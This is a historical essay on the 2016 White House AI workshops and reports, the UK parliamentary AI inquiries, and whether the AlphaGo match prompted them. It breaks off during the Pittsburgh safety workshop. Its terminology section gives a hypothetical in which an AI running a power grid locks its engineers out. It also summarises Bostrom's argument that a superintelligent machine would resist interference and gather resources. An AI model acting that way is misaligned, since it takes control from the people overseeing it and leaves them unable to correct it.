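# The Obama White House's 2016 AI Workshops and Reports and the UK Parliament's AI Inquiries

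## The institutions, the terms and the AlphaGo match

In 2016 the administration of US President Barack Obama held five public workshops on artificial intelligence (AI) and invited written comments from the public. It published a policy report and a national research plan in October, and a report on AI and jobs in December. A committee of the UK House of Commons ran an inquiry into robotics and AI over much of the same period, and the House of Lords appointed a committee on AI in 2017. The history of these workshops and inquiries raises two questions. The first is how much attention officials, politicians and witnesses gave to the danger that very capable future machines might escape human control. The second is whether the workshops and inquiries were prompted by a match in March 2016, in which a computer program called AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players in the world of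 the board game Go.

### The White House bodies

The Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP), which ran the workshops, is a small advisory office inside the Executive Office of the President. Earlier presidents took scientific advice from boards that their successors often disbanded, and Richard Nixon abolished the arrangement altogether. Congress responded in 1976 by establishing OSTP by law. *The Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP)* (Blevins, 2023), a study for Congress's research service, describes its duties as advising the president on science and technology and helping the budget office review what agencies want to spend on research. Much of its staff is on loan, and by the end of the Obama years it had about 70 fellows and officials seconded from elsewhere. Its director under Obama, John Holdren, was also the president's science adviser.

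Holdren's second post put him in charge of the National Science and Technology Council (NSTC), through which US departments and agencies coordinate their science policy. President Bill Clinton created it by executive order in 1993. It is formally a cabinet-level body chaired by the president, but Blevins found that the president and cabinet members rarely attend, and that OSTP staff do the work with agency officials. Congress gives it no funding of its own, so the participating agencies cover its running costs.

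In May 2016 the National Science and Technology Council (NSTC) chartered a Subcommittee on Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence. Ed Felten of OSTP and Michael Garris of the National Institute of Standards and Technology co-chaired it. Twenty departments and agencies had seats, from Education to the Central Intelligence Agency, alongside seven White House offices. Part of the subcommittee's job was "to watch for the arrival of important technology milestones" in AI. It also wrote the October report, *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2016), and the NSTC's Committee on Technology reviewed and agreed to the text. The report's judgements are therefore those of federal officials, not of the academics and company researchers who spoke at the workshops.

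The October report makes recommendations that federal agencies and people outside government are legally free to ignore. It is not a statute, which only Congress can pass; a regulation, which an agency makes under powers Congress has given it; or an executive order, which a president can sign to order agencies to act.

The limits are clearest in budgeting. Each year OSTP and the budget office write a joint memorandum on research priorities. Agencies then draft their budgets and negotiate them with the budget office. OSTP advises throughout, but as Blevins described the process, the president, the budget director and the cabinet make the final choices, and their budget is only a proposal to Congress. A White House report can set out the president's priorities for agencies, and these carry weight while the president is in office, but Obama had just over three months left when the October report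 came out.

### Select committees at Westminster

A UK select committee is separate from the government and scrutinises it. Its members come from several parties in the Commons, the Lords or both. Ministers and others on the government payroll may not join.

Each government department has a Commons committee of up to 11 members that examines its spending, policies and administration, according to the UK Parliament's official guide, *Select Committees*. The Commons Science and Technology Committee, which ran the inquiry into robotics and AI, fitted this pattern loosely. It shadowed the Government Office for Science, a unit within the business department, according to *Select Committees* (2019), a guide from the Hansard Society, a research charity that studies Parliament. Lords committees do not follow departments. Some are permanent and cover a broad subject. Others, including the Lords committee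 on AI, are temporary special inquiry committees that take up one issue and finish within about a year.

An inquiry usually begins with terms of reference, a short statement of its scope, and a call for written evidence. Academics, companies, campaign groups and individuals send submissions, and the committee invites some of them to give oral evidence. It may also hire specialist advisers by the day. The members then agree a report with recommendations. *Select committees*, an explainer from the Institute for Government, a London think tank, explains that chairs try to win every member's support because a unanimous report has more force across the parties.

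The government then responds to the report. Ministers have undertaken to do this within two months where possible, but they often take longer. According to the dates in the UK Parliament's *Robotics and artificial intelligence inquiry*, the official record of the Commons inquiry, the response appeared 96 days after the report. The undertaking requires only a reply, so a government can meet it while rejecting every recommendation.

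Committees can send for witnesses and documents, but they cannot compel ministers to attend, and the Institute for Government notes a general view that they have no real way to force anyone else to comply. They rely on goodwill and on the embarrassment a refusal would cause. Commons committees cease to exist when Parliament dissolves for a general election, which is why the record of the robotics and AI inquiry stops on 3 May 2017.

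OSTP worked for the president, whose agencies would have to act, but nothing obliged those agencies to answer its report in public. The British committees had no role in making policy, but they could expect a published reply to their recommendations.

### Narrow AI, general AI, superintelligence and long-term risk

Practitioners have never agreed on one definition of AI. Some use the term for any computer system whose behaviour people would ordinarily think needs intelligence. Others reserve it for systems that choose suitable actions to reach a goal. People also tend to stop calling a technique AI once it becomes routine. The terms that matter most for the 2016 documents describe how broad a system's abilities are and how they compare with a person's.

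A narrow AI system is built for one kind of task. For example, a program that spots fraudulent log-ins to an online service may do that job better than any clerk, but it can do nothing else.

Engineers usually build such a program by machine learning, a method that the National Science and Technology Council explained with this same case. They gather records of past log-ins, each labelled as fraudulent or genuine, and set some aside for testing. They choose a model, a mathematical rule with adjustable numbers called parameters, and an objective function, which scores how well the rule fits the remaining records. They then train the model by adjusting the parameters to raise the score, and test it on the records they set aside to see whether it works on cases not used in training. In deep learning the model is a neural network, made of many simple units that each combine several input numbers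 into one output and pass it on. Such a network can have hundreds of millions of parameters. Engineers can read every one of them and still be unable to give a simple reason for a particular answer.

In 2016, general AI, also called artificial general intelligence or AGI, meant a future system at least as capable as a person across the full range of cognitive tasks. The same system could, for example, draft a contract and learn to diagnose skin disease without anyone writing a new program. Nobody had built one, and researchers could not do so simply by combining the methods behind narrow systems, because each application seemed to need its own method.

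Superintelligence is AI whose general intelligence greatly exceeds that of humans. A system that surpassed the best scientists, negotiators and military planners at their own work would qualify, but a chess computer that beats every grandmaster does not, because it is better only at chess. One proposed route is an "intelligence explosion", in which an AI system designs a better one, which designs a better one again, until machines are far more intelligent than humans. The National Science and Technology Council described this idea but thought it far from certain that such a process was likely or even possible. Machine intelligence might instead keep rising gradually after passing the human level.

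Long-term risk is the possibility that AI matching or exceeding human abilities escapes control or causes a catastrophe. Suppose engineers put a very capable system in charge of a national power grid and instruct it to keep the supply stable. The system calculates that human interference is the main cause of instability and locks the engineers out. It has followed its instructions exactly, but this is a failure of value alignment, the term researchers use for making an AI system's goals and behaviour match what people want. Harms from systems already in use are different because people can still intervene, as when the owner of a self-driving car that has misread a junction and killed someone switches it off.

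### AlphaGo

DeepMind, a London company that Google had bought in 2014, built AlphaGo. Go is a Chinese game more than 2,500 years old in which two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines, trying to surround territory and each other's stones. Computers play such games by looking ahead through a tree of moves and replies. If a player has about *b* choices each turn and the game lasts *d* moves, the tree has roughly *b*ᵈ endings. *How the Computer Beat the Go Master*, which the neuroscientist Christof Koch wrote for Scientific American during the match with Lee, gives about 10¹²³ endings for chess, with 35 choices and 80 moves, and about 10³⁶⁰ for Go, with 250 choices and 150 moves.

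No computer can search the full game tree of chess or Go. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, instead searched very quickly and scored positions with a rule its programmers had written by hand. Go players judge positions largely by feel, and nobody had turned that judgment into a rule.

DeepMind trained neural networks to learn the judgement and used them to steer the search. Silver and Hassabis (2016) described two networks in *AlphaGo*, the developers' own account. The policy network picks out the moves most likely to be good in a given position, so the program ignores most of the 250 or so available. The value network estimates who will win from a given position, so the program need not play every line out to the end. Both networks guide a procedure called Monte Carlo tree search. AlphaGo simulates the rest of the game many times, concentrating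 on moves that have turned out well so far, and then makes the move that has done best.

The policy network first learned from 30 million positions in games between strong human players, until it could predict the human's next move 57 per cent of the time, compared with a previous record of 44 per cent. It then played thousands of games against versions of itself, and the team adjusted it towards whatever won, a trial-and-error method called reinforcement learning. The value network learned from positions from this self-play. Koch pointed out that AlphaGo maximises its chance of winning regardless of the margin. It would choose a 90 per cent chance of winning by two stones over an 85 per cent chance of winning by fifty.

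From 5 to 9 October 2015, AlphaGo played Fan Hui, the European Go champion, in private in London and won all five games. No program had previously beaten a professional on a full-sized board without a handicap. DeepMind kept the result secret until 27 January 2016, when it published a paper in the journal *Nature* and announced a match against Lee Sedol, the holder of 18 world titles.

That match took place in Seoul from 9 to 15 March 2016. AlphaGo won 4–1, losing only the fourth game. According to Google DeepMind's *AlphaGo*, more than 200 million people watched. AlphaGo's move 37 in the second game looked like a mistake to professional commentators but later proved decisive. DeepMind put the odds of such a move at one in 10,000, and gave the same odds for Lee's move 78 in the game he won.

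The result surprised people for two reasons. Before AlphaGo the best Go programs had played only at amateur level, and experts expected a win over a top professional to take at least another ten years. That forecast appears in DeepMind's own publicity and makes the company look good, but Koch, who had no part in the project, reported much the same expectation. The second surprise came in Seoul. Judging from the published games against Fan, who ranked far below him, Lee had predicted that he would win 5–0 or at worst 4–1. Lee (2024), in *8 years later*, admitted that he had expected an easy victory. But Hajin Lee, secretary-general of the International Go Federation, had rated the two sides' chances as equal. Those who backed Lee Sedol could not see how much the program had improved since October.

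AlphaGo was narrow AI by any definition in use in 2016, since it could only play Go. Silver and Hassabis thought its methods mattered most, because the program had learned from examples and from its own games and had no hand-written rules of strategy. They hoped to apply the same techniques to climate modelling and disease analysis. Koch regarded the algorithms as familiar techniques combined through excellent engineering, but he went further than the developers in suggesting that improvement through self-play might be central to any intelligent system, including general AI.

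### Dates

| Date | Event | Body responsible |
|---|---|---|
| 27 January 2016 | Announcement of AlphaGo's 5–0 win over Fan Hui | DeepMind |
| 9–15 March 2016 | AlphaGo's 4–1 win over Lee Sedol in Seoul | DeepMind |
| 22 March 2016 | Opening of the inquiry into robotics and AI | Commons Science and Technology Committee |
| 3 May 2016 | Announcement of the workshops and the new AI subcommittee | OSTP |
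| May–July 2016 | Five public workshops | OSTP, with universities and other hosts |
| June 2016 | Request for written public comments, which drew 161 responses | OSTP |
| 12 October 2016 | Report, "Robotics and artificial intelligence" | Commons Science and Technology Committee |
| 12 October 2016 | The October report and the national research plan | NSTC |
| 20 December 2016 | Report, "Artificial Intelligence, Automation, and the Economy" | Executive Office of the President |
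| 16 January 2017 | Publication of the response to the Commons report | UK government |
| 29 June 2017 | Appointment of the Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence | House of Lords |
| 16 April 2018 | Report, "AI in the UK: ready, willing and able?" | Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence |
| June 2018 | Response to the Lords report | UK government |

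## How the inquiries began and whether AlphaGo prompted them

Officials in Washington and London were working on issues related to AI before DeepMind announced AlphaGo. The White House had published two reports on big data, the US Department of Transportation was preparing for self-driving cars, and the UK government had chosen robotics as one of eight technologies to support. Several famous people had also warned the public about superintelligence. The evidence that AlphaGo prompted the inquiries is mostly their timing. The Commons committee opened its inquiry seven days after the match with Lee ended, and OSTP announced its workshops seven weeks after the match.

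### Washington before March 2016

The October report grew partly out of earlier work on big data, the collection and analysis of very large sets of records, many of them about people. Obama's staff published "Big Data: Seizing Opportunities, Preserving Values" in May 2014. That month the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology published a companion report on privacy. A third report, on algorithms and civil rights, followed in May 2016. Holdren and Megan Smith, the US chief technology officer, wrote in their introductory letter that the October report built on all three.

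The White House's work on big data led directly to AI, because machine learning works from past records and any unfairness in them can pass into the finished program. For example, if a company trains a program to screen job applicants on ten years of its own hiring decisions, and its managers have mostly hired men, the program will tend to prefer men, even though nobody told it to. The National Science and Technology Council wrote that using AI in consequential decisions about people involved the same concerns about justice, fairness and accountability that officials had raised in 2014. This strand of the White House's work began almost two years before the AlphaGo match, so the match did not prompt it.

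Other departments encountered AI in things they bought or regulated. In November 2012 the Department of Defense ordered senior officials to review, before formal development began, any weapon able to select and attack targets by itself. The Federal Aviation Administration opened a register of small drones in December 2015. On 14 January 2016, thirteen days before DeepMind announced the win over Fan Hui, the Department of Transportation said that Obama's next budget would seek nearly $4 billion for automated and connected vehicles. Princeton Info's *Princeton at the White House* reports a later talk at Princeton in which Ed Felten, the deputy US chief technology officer who led OSTP's work on AI, said that self-driving cars never came up in Obama's first term but were a pressing matter by the end of his second.

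Machine learning was also producing results that officials could not easily ignore. The best program's error rate on a well-known photo-labelling test fell from 26 per cent in 2011 to 3.5 per cent in 2015, compared with about 5 per cent for people. In *The National Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Strategic Plan* (2016), the National Science and Technology Council counted six times as many journal articles mentioning deep learning in 2015 as in 2013. It also cited a fourfold rise in venture capital for AI start-ups between 2013 and 2014.

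The US government spent about $1.1 billion in 2015 on unclassified research in AI-related technologies, yet the body that coordinates federal computing research had no working group for AI. This gap was a good reason to create an AI subcommittee, and officials could have noticed it in any year.

OSTP had few people to work on AI. Felten, a Princeton computer scientist known for computer security, arrived in the spring of 2015, around the time the government discovered that hackers had stolen its personnel records. In Princeton University's *Returning from Washington, Felten seeks dialogue between technology and policy* (2017), he recalled spending less time on cybersecurity than he would have guessed, and probably more on AI and machine learning than on anything else. Terah Lyons, a policy adviser at OSTP, led the office's policy on AI and emerging technologies, according to her Stanford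 HAI profile, *Terah Lyons*.

Felten's workload and the administration's schedule could explain the spring 2016 launch without AlphaGo. Felten said that colleagues in his office divided the work partly by expertise and partly by who had free time. One of his big jobs, a national cybersecurity plan, ended when Obama announced the plan in February 2016. The administration would end in January 2017, so a public report had to come out by the autumn, and the workshops informing it had to take place by the summer. But Felten did not say when the AI work began, so this explanation remains an inference.

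### Warnings about superintelligence, 2014–2015

Public concern about long-term risk from AI rose sharply in the two years before the match. In July 2014 the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence*. He argued that a machine far more intelligent than people would probably resist interference and gather resources, because both help with almost any goal. He thought people might get only one chance to set its goals correctly, so researchers had to work out how to control such a machine before anyone built one.

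Others made the point more dramatically. In October 2014 Elon Musk, who runs the car company Tesla, compared developing AI to summoning a demon. In December the physicist Stephen Hawking told the BBC that full artificial intelligence could end the human race.

In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute, a new charity concerned with catastrophic risks, held a conference for AI researchers in Puerto Rico. An open letter from the meeting called for research on keeping AI systems beneficial and under control. Hawking and Musk signed it, as did the founders of DeepMind, who were then building AlphaGo. Musk gave the institute $10 million for research grants. The letter was much less alarming than the newspaper coverage, and it gave mainstream computer scientists a way to discuss long-term risk without predicting disaster.

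In its October report, the National Science and Technology Council listed the Puerto Rico conference among several attempts by experts to forecast the future of AI, alongside a panel that the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence had convened in 2009. The report's passage on superintelligence also noted that recent statements by influential industry leaders had drawn attention to the fear of losing control. The Council did not name these leaders, but nearly all readers in 2016 would have thought of Musk.

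Musk has said that he used his only one-on-one meeting with President Obama to press for AI regulation (Mollman, 2023, *Elon Musk agrees A.I. will hit people 'like an asteroid'*). He repeated the story under oath in April 2026 at the trial of his lawsuit against OpenAI, which he had helped to found. He placed the meeting in 2015 and testified that AI was still largely ignored at the time, according to VCPost's *Elon Musk Says He Warned Obama About AI Risks* (2026).

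If Musk has the year right, the president heard a warning about long-term risk before AlphaGo became public, and perhaps a year before OSTP announced its workshops. But both accounts come from Musk, and he gave the second in a case where it helped him to appear long concerned about AI safety. Felten's accounts don't connect the meeting to OSTP's work either. He remembered "people reading things and hearing things" and a general sense that the institution should look into the idea, not an instruction from the president. Lyons did recall, in a 2018 podcast from the accounting firm EY, that Obama took a personal interest in the AI work, but that doesn't show that he started it.

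### Robotics policy in the UK

The British inquiry, by contrast, had its background in industrial policy. In 2012 the government named "Eight Great Technologies" that it thought could bring growth, including big data, energy storage, and robotics and autonomous systems (RAS). A special interest group then wrote a national RAS strategy, which Innovate UK, the government's innovation agency, published in 2014.

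The government replied in March 2015 and agreed to set up a RAS Leadership Council to oversee the strategy. According to the UK Parliament page on the Commons inquiry, the special interest group also published a survey of British robotics that year, and the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council, which funds university research, launched a network for robotics researchers.

The committee's page gives only those events as background to the inquiry, and does not mention AlphaGo, DeepMind or the dangers of superintelligence. The inquiry opened on 22 March 2016, about a year after the government's reply, which is a natural time for a select committee to check whether ministers have kept a promise. The inquiry's title, "Robotics and artificial intelligence", also points towards robotics policy because it puts robotics first. AlphaGo was not a robot, and a member of DeepMind's staff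 had to place its stones on the board.

The RAS strategy explains why the members thought robotics was within their remit, but not why they began the inquiry on 22 March instead of in January or June. A committee may have a topic on its list for months and take it up in the week when the newspapers are full of it.

The House of Lords appointed its committee on 29 June 2017, more than fifteen months after the AlphaGo match, to consider the economic, ethical and social implications of advances in AI. Peers propose subjects for these temporary committees, and the Lords Liaison Committee recommends a few for each session. By the time the committee was appointed, the White House and the Commons committee had both reported, and the UK government had answered the Commons report, so the Lords had more recent reasons than the match to look at AI. The remit's only connection to AlphaGo is that it covers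 advances in AI generally, and AlphaGo was one of them.

### Caused, hastened or illustrated

People who say that AlphaGo "prompted" the inquiries may mean one of three things. They may mean that without AlphaGo there would have been no workshops and no Commons inquiry in 2016. They may mean that officials and politicians who would have acted anyway acted sooner or did more because of it. Or they may mean only that it gave people a familiar example of what AI could do.

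If AlphaGo caused an inquiry, the organisers should have had no plans for it before DeepMind's announcement of 27 January 2016, and some of them should have mentioned the match when explaining why they acted. If AlphaGo only hastened an inquiry, there should be earlier plans and a visible change after the match, such as an earlier date, a larger budget or a wider scope. If the organisers only used AlphaGo as an illustration, the only evidence should be mentions of it in their descriptions of AI, not in their reasons for acting.

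In South Korea, there is direct evidence that AlphaGo prompted government action. On 17 March 2016, two days after Lee lost the last game in Seoul, the government announced that it would put one trillion won (about $860 million) into AI research over five years. President Park Geun-hye, who had authority over the money, spoke of the "AlphaGo shock" and said that the country was lucky to have learned the importance of AI before it was too late.

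Park's statement shows that the match affected the decision, but not whether it caused the programme or hastened it. Ministries seldom put together a five-year plan in two days, so the Korean government had probably done some of the work already. Neither OSTP nor the Commons committee made a comparable statement in any of its main accounts of why it acted.

South Korea also had more reason to react than the United States or Britain. Lee was a national figure there, and he was playing at home, in a game with a large Korean following. American and British politicians had no similar defeat to explain, so the absence of a speech like Park's is less surprising in their countries than it would have been in South Korea.

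### Dates and planning time

All of the inquiries opened after the AlphaGo match, so it could have played a part in each of them. So could almost everything else that happened in AI in 2014 and 2015. Knowing how long each organiser needed to prepare would help show whether AlphaGo prompted the inquiries.

The Commons committee met every week, so it could have chosen a subject and issued its call for evidence between 15 and 22 March, particularly as its staff already knew the subject from the RAS strategy. It could also have started work after the January announcement, which would have given it nearly eight weeks. The short gap therefore does not show whether the members had planned the inquiry before the match or were reacting to it.

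OSTP had more to arrange, and its plans were well advanced when Felten announced four workshops on 3 May. Robohub's *White House launches public workshops on AI issues* (2016) listed the first for 24 May at the University of Washington's law school, with the university's Tech Policy Lab as joint host. For the last, on 7 July in New York, the organisers already had a hall, five themes and support from Google Open Research and Microsoft Research. *White House Wants to Discuss the Pros and Cons of Artificial Intelligence* (Darrow, 2016), published on the day of the announcement, named scheduled speakers including Kate Crawford of Microsoft Research and Meredith Whittaker of Google, and mentioned others from at least six universities.

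OSTP also had to set up the AI subcommittee and bring in the National Economic Council, the president's economic policy staff, which co-hosted two workshops. Felten wrote that the subcommittee would meet the following week. *National Strategy on Artificial Intelligence*, a set of slides by Garris, the subcommittee's other co-chair, gives 6 May as the date of the group's charter, three days after the announcement.

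OSTP could have done all this in the seven weeks after Lee's defeat, because the White House can get quick answers from universities and companies, but it seems more likely that at least some of the conversations began earlier. Even so, AlphaGo had been public knowledge since 27 January, and fourteen weeks is ample time to arrange four meetings. Ruling out AlphaGo as the cause would require evidence that OSTP was planning the workshops before that date. The big-data reports and the vehicle budget show only that the White House was interested in related subjects by then.

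Events after 3 May slightly support the idea that AlphaGo hastened the work, because the project grew. OSTP added a fifth workshop, held at Stanford University on 23 June, and the new subcommittee ordered the research plan on 15 June. According to Garris, drafting of the October report began in May and drafting of the research plan in June. But these additions came two to three months after the match, and they look like the normal growth of a project that was attracting interest. An official hurrying because of AlphaGo would presumably have ordered the research plan at the start.

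Three missing facts would help show whether AlphaGo prompted the inquiries. The first is the date OSTP first approached the universities. If it first wrote to Ryan Calo, co-director of the Tech Policy Lab, in December 2015, AlphaGo cannot have caused the workshops, but if it first wrote in late March 2016, the case for AlphaGo becomes much stronger. Calo should know the date for Seattle, where the lab's *Artificial Intelligence* (2016) lists him among the speakers, and Crawford and Whittaker should know it for New York. The second is the date the Commons committee chose its subject, which Nicola Blackwood, its chair when the inquiry opened, is well placed to give. The third is why the Liaison Committee preferred AI to rival proposals for a Lords inquiry.

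### The reasons the organisers gave

Felten explained the White House's work in his own words three times, and he did not name AlphaGo on any of these occasions.

In the announcement of 3 May, Felten wrote that after years of slow progress "a series of breakthroughs in the research community and industry" had brought momentum and investment to AI. He described what AI could do for medicine, teaching and transport, and discussed jobs, safety and regulation. He stressed that existing AI handled only narrow tasks and was nothing like general human intelligence. He did not mention long-term risk, but he warned that AI systems can behave in surprising ways and that the growing use of AI to run machinery made complex technologies harder to predict and control.

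AlphaGo was probably one of the breakthroughs Felten had in mind, since anyone listing recent successes in AI in May 2016 would have thought of it. But AlphaGo was only the latest in the series he was writing about, which began years earlier and would have existed without it.

At the Seattle workshop on 24 May, the podcast host Kent Bye asked Felten what had prompted the discussion. Felten answered, in Voices of VR's *The White House on the AI Revolution*, that interest in AI had appeared "really all over the place". He mentioned more press coverage, more investment by industry, more use of AI across government, and policy questions about autonomous aircraft and self-driving cars. He ended with "a certain amount of chatter" about a few people's fears over jobs and the long-term effects of very intelligent systems.

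This answer is the most useful evidence on the American side. Felten ran the project, he was speaking three weeks after its launch, and the question invited him to name a trigger. AlphaGo was the most famous AI story of the year, and he had no obvious reason to hide its influence. He did mention press coverage, though, and much of that spring's coverage was about the match. That coverage may have made it easier for OSTP to get attention and approval for a project on AI, which would have contributed slightly to the timing.

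Eleven months later, back at Princeton, Felten was asked again and gave three motives. Companies such as Google and IBM were calling AI the most important subject they were working on. Researchers were reporting that machines could do things that had seemed far off 15 or 20 years before, and he cited image recognition, translation and self-driving cars. Finally, Hawking, Musk and others had raised the possibility that people might build a machine of superhuman intelligence and "lose control of our destiny". He said that such public talk "motivates government taking a look".

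Long-term risk is thus more likely than AlphaGo to have been one of the causes of the White House's work. Felten included it among the reasons in both interviews but gave it more weight in 2017 than in 2016, perhaps because he felt freer to do so after leaving office. In May 2016 he was representing an administration that wanted a practical discussion, and "chatter" was a safe word for a subject that many researchers found embarrassing. Hindsight may also have altered his memory. But the two lists are similar enough to trust in outline, and both include fear of superintelligence as one motive among several, not the leading one.

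Other officials gave even more general reasons. Bryan Biegel and James Kurose co-chaired the body responsible for the research plan, which the National Science and Technology Council published. They wrote in its covering letter that AI was beginning to affect daily life in medicine, transport and education, and that the White House had announced its actions of 3 May in response. Garris, in his slides, attributed the new wave of AI to more data, better algorithms, more powerful computers and mobile connectivity. These developments were all gradual, so they are better at explaining why the White House acted than when.

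Two reporters who covered the launch also linked it to developments other than AlphaGo, though it came only seven weeks after a match with a worldwide audience. *White House studying benefits and risks of AI*, published by the government technology news site FedScoop, connected the launch with two recent warnings. Arati Prabhakar, director of the Pentagon's research agency DARPA, had said the week before that the best image-recognition systems beat most people on average but made mistakes no human would make. Musk had suggested that AI might threaten humanity's existence. Darrow, writing in Fortune, pointed to Microsoft, Google and IBM, which were all buying or developing AI. These were journalists' guesses about context, and they carry less weight than Felten's answers.

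No account comparable to Felten's explains how the Commons inquiry began. The committee's page gives the history of RAS policy, but this is more a list of relevant documents than an explanation, so it doesn't show that AlphaGo had no influence on the members.

### Where AlphaGo and Go appear

AlphaGo's name is easy to look for, and the results differ from one document to the next.

| Date | Document or statement | Does it name AlphaGo or Go? | Closest passage |
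|---|---|---|---|
| 3 May 2016 | Felten's announcement, reprinted by Robohub | No | "Breakthroughs" in research and industry |
| 24 May 2016 | Felten's interview with Voices of VR | No | More discussion of AI in the press |
| 12 October 2016 | The October report | No | "Playing strategic games" as a use of narrow AI |
| October 2016 | The research plan | Yes, both | Go (2016) in a list of tasks at which AI first beat people, with AlphaGo in a footnote |
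| 12 October 2016 | Statement by the Commons committee's interim chair | Go only | Go as an example of a narrow role for AI |
| April 2017 | Felten's interview with Princeton University | No | Image recognition, translation and self-driving cars |

Surprisingly, the October report leaves AlphaGo out of its short history of AI, although work on the report began within two months of the match. The history includes a list of AI's successes, which names commercial products such as IBM's Deep Blue and Watson and Apple's Siri. Its example of progress since 2010 is the photograph-labelling test. The report mentions DeepMind only in a footnote, as one of the organisations that had sent comments about autonomous weapons.

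One likely reason for the omission is that a win at Go did not help the drafters judge whether general AI was getting closer, which was the question they cared about. Researchers at the workshops suggested milestones such as a robot that could do all the routine housework as well as a person, or a program that could apply what it had learned in one task to many others. A program that played only Go met neither. AlphaGo may still have helped start the project, since a report need not retell its origins, but the omission makes it hard to believe that the drafters saw themselves as responding to the match.

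The research plan lists six tasks at which AI had first surpassed human performance: chess in 1997, trivia in 2011, Atari games in 2013, image recognition and speech recognition in 2015, and Go in 2016. A footnote cites a news story about AlphaGo's final result against Lee. The plan uses the list to argue that such milestones were arriving faster and that machine learning was replacing hand-written rules. AlphaGo is only an illustration here, since the argument would be almost as strong with the other five examples alone. Two pages later, the plan adds that virtually all progress had been in narrow AI, with little in general AI.

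In Britain, the Commons committee published its report on 12 October, seven months after the match. Its interim chair, Tania Mathias, said in a statement carried in Wired-Gov's *Government thinking on AI and robotics needs reboot* (2016) that AI had some way to go before it resembled the robots of Star Wars. For the moment, she said, its machines had "narrow and specific roles", such as recognising voices or playing Go. She was using the game to show how limited AI still was.

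## The White House workshops and public comments, May to September 2016

OSTP held the four workshops that Felten had announced and added a fifth at Stanford University. Inside Privacy (2016), a law firm's blog, listed the original four the day after the announcement. The National Science and Technology Council counted more than 2,000 people at the public sessions, not including online viewers.

| Date | Subject | Place and OSTP's co-hosts | Attendance |
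|---|---|---|---|
| 24 May | Law and governance | Seattle: University of Washington, National Economic Council | Full auditorium |
| 7 June | Social good | Washington: Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, Computing Community Consortium | More than 3,500 online |
| 23 June | Emerging topics | Palo Alto: Stanford University | More than 300 |
| 28 June | Safety and control | Pittsburgh: Carnegie Mellon University | 17 invited experts, with 70 to 100 people in the room at a time |
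| 7 July | Social and economic impacts | New York: New York University, National Economic Council | 100 experts by day, the public in the evening |

Government staff also attended separate meetings that the co-hosts arranged around the public events. In Pittsburgh and New York, much of the expert discussion took place in those meetings.

### Seattle: law and governance

The first workshop covered whether the government should regulate AI, and its hosts thought it was too early to do so. According to MIT Technology Review's *What to Do When a Robot Is the Guilty Party* (2016), Felten said that officials were "nowhere near the point of broadly regulating AI". He said the challenge was to keep AI safe, controllable and predictable as it got smarter. Ryan Calo, one of the organisers, wanted the government to use its other powers, such as purchasing and coordinating its agencies.

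Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence in Seattle, gave the keynote. Two months after AlphaGo's win, he said that machine learning was still in its Dark Ages and generally worked only on well-structured problems, such as board games and highway driving. He was more worried about AI going unused, because hospital errors were killing patients it might have saved.

Etzioni also argued that there was ample time to deal with general AI and that jobs and privacy should come first, according to Conn (2016) in *The White House Considers the Future of AI*, an account written for the Future of Life Institute. When an audience member asked about this, Etzioni conceded that software would behave in more unexpected ways as it grew more complex. He added that people might do bad things with AI that worked perfectly well.

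Speakers spent most of the afternoon discussing who should answer for an AI system's mistakes. Boyle (2016), in *White House brings first AI workshop to UW*, quoted Etzioni's view that "My Robot Did It" is no excuse. Jack Balkin of Yale Law School said the trouble lay with people who use technology to oppress others in finance, criminal justice and education. Several academics supported a legal duty for "information fiduciaries", which would require anyone who collects large amounts of personal data and runs AI on it to act in good faith, much as a doctor or lawyer must towards a client. A company that trained a system on poor data could then be liable for the result.

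At the Seattle workshop and later, speakers repeatedly cited software that scores how likely a defendant is to reoffend. Some judges used such scores in bail and sentencing decisions, and the news organisation ProPublica had just published evidence that one commercial tool was biased against black defendants. One speaker suggested treating such tools like government agencies. Legislators delegate decisions to an agency because it has expertise, but they also limit its authority, require fair procedures and oversee its work. Several speakers wanted some form of explanation for each decision an AI system made. The AI experts replied that this would be difficult because the systems were so complex and used so much data.

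### Washington: AI for social good

The second workshop, at the Willard hotel, was mostly a display of projects. Stephen Smith of Carnegie Mellon was building traffic lights that anticipate traffic instead of reacting to it. Milind Tambe had written programs based on game theory to improve security at airports and ports, and was adapting them to help stop poaching in Uganda and Malaysia. Tanya Berger-Wolf tracked individual animals by their markings in thousands of tourists' photographs.

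The speakers acknowledged problems with bad data. Tom Dietterich, president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, told Conn that volunteer bird watchers go only where they expect to find birds, and police patrol only where they expect to find criminals. A program trained on either set of records learns where people looked for birds or crime. Dietterich said that machine-learning researchers had developed algorithms that model this bias and correct for it if the records vary enough, but that nothing can be done when the bias is extreme.

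An early version of the traffic-light program in Smith's project had left out pedestrians. Conn, whose employer worked on catastrophic risks, thought that a similar omission in a more powerful system could do far more harm. The speakers do not seem to have drawn that conclusion, but the mistake illustrates the first problem that came up in Pittsburgh three weeks later.

### Palo Alto: emerging topics

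The added workshop was part of the Global Entrepreneurship Summit, which the US government was hosting at Stanford that week. Fifteen people spoke over four hours, according to Stanford Report's *At Stanford, experts explore artificial intelligence’s social benefits* (2016). Russ Altman, a professor of bioengineering, and Fei-Fei Li, who directed Stanford's AI laboratory, chaired it. Megan Smith, the US chief technology officer, spoke about the government's uses of AI, from planning space missions to forecasting job growth, and asked how to bring everyone into the discussion. Li asked whether AI would become a force of destruction or a source of hope, and said part of the answer was to bring more women into computer science.

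Li had been more direct beforehand, in Stanford Report's *Stanford and White House host experts to discuss future social benefits* (2016). She complained that poor understanding caused the public to swing between too much optimism and too much pessimism, and said that neither the Terminator nor Baymax, a cuddly film robot, was about to move in next door.

The co-host was Stanford's One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence. Its first report looked only as far as 2030 and covered everyday uses of AI in cities, such as transport and public safety. Barbara Grosz of Harvard, a member of the group, said they had wanted to ground the study in real life.

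### Pittsburgh: safety and control

The fourth workshop came closest to addressing long-term risk. William Scherlis, the Carnegie Mellon software engineer who organised it, told Spice (2016), in *Workshop Explores How Artificial Intelligence Can Be Engineered for Safety and Control*, that AI was still at a formative stage, so engineers could build safety into their ordinary practice instead of adding it later. Carnegie Mellon University's announcement, *Workshop on Safety and Control for Artificial Intelligence* (2016), reported that some experts thought the ability to build in safety mattered more to the future of AI than better algorithms.

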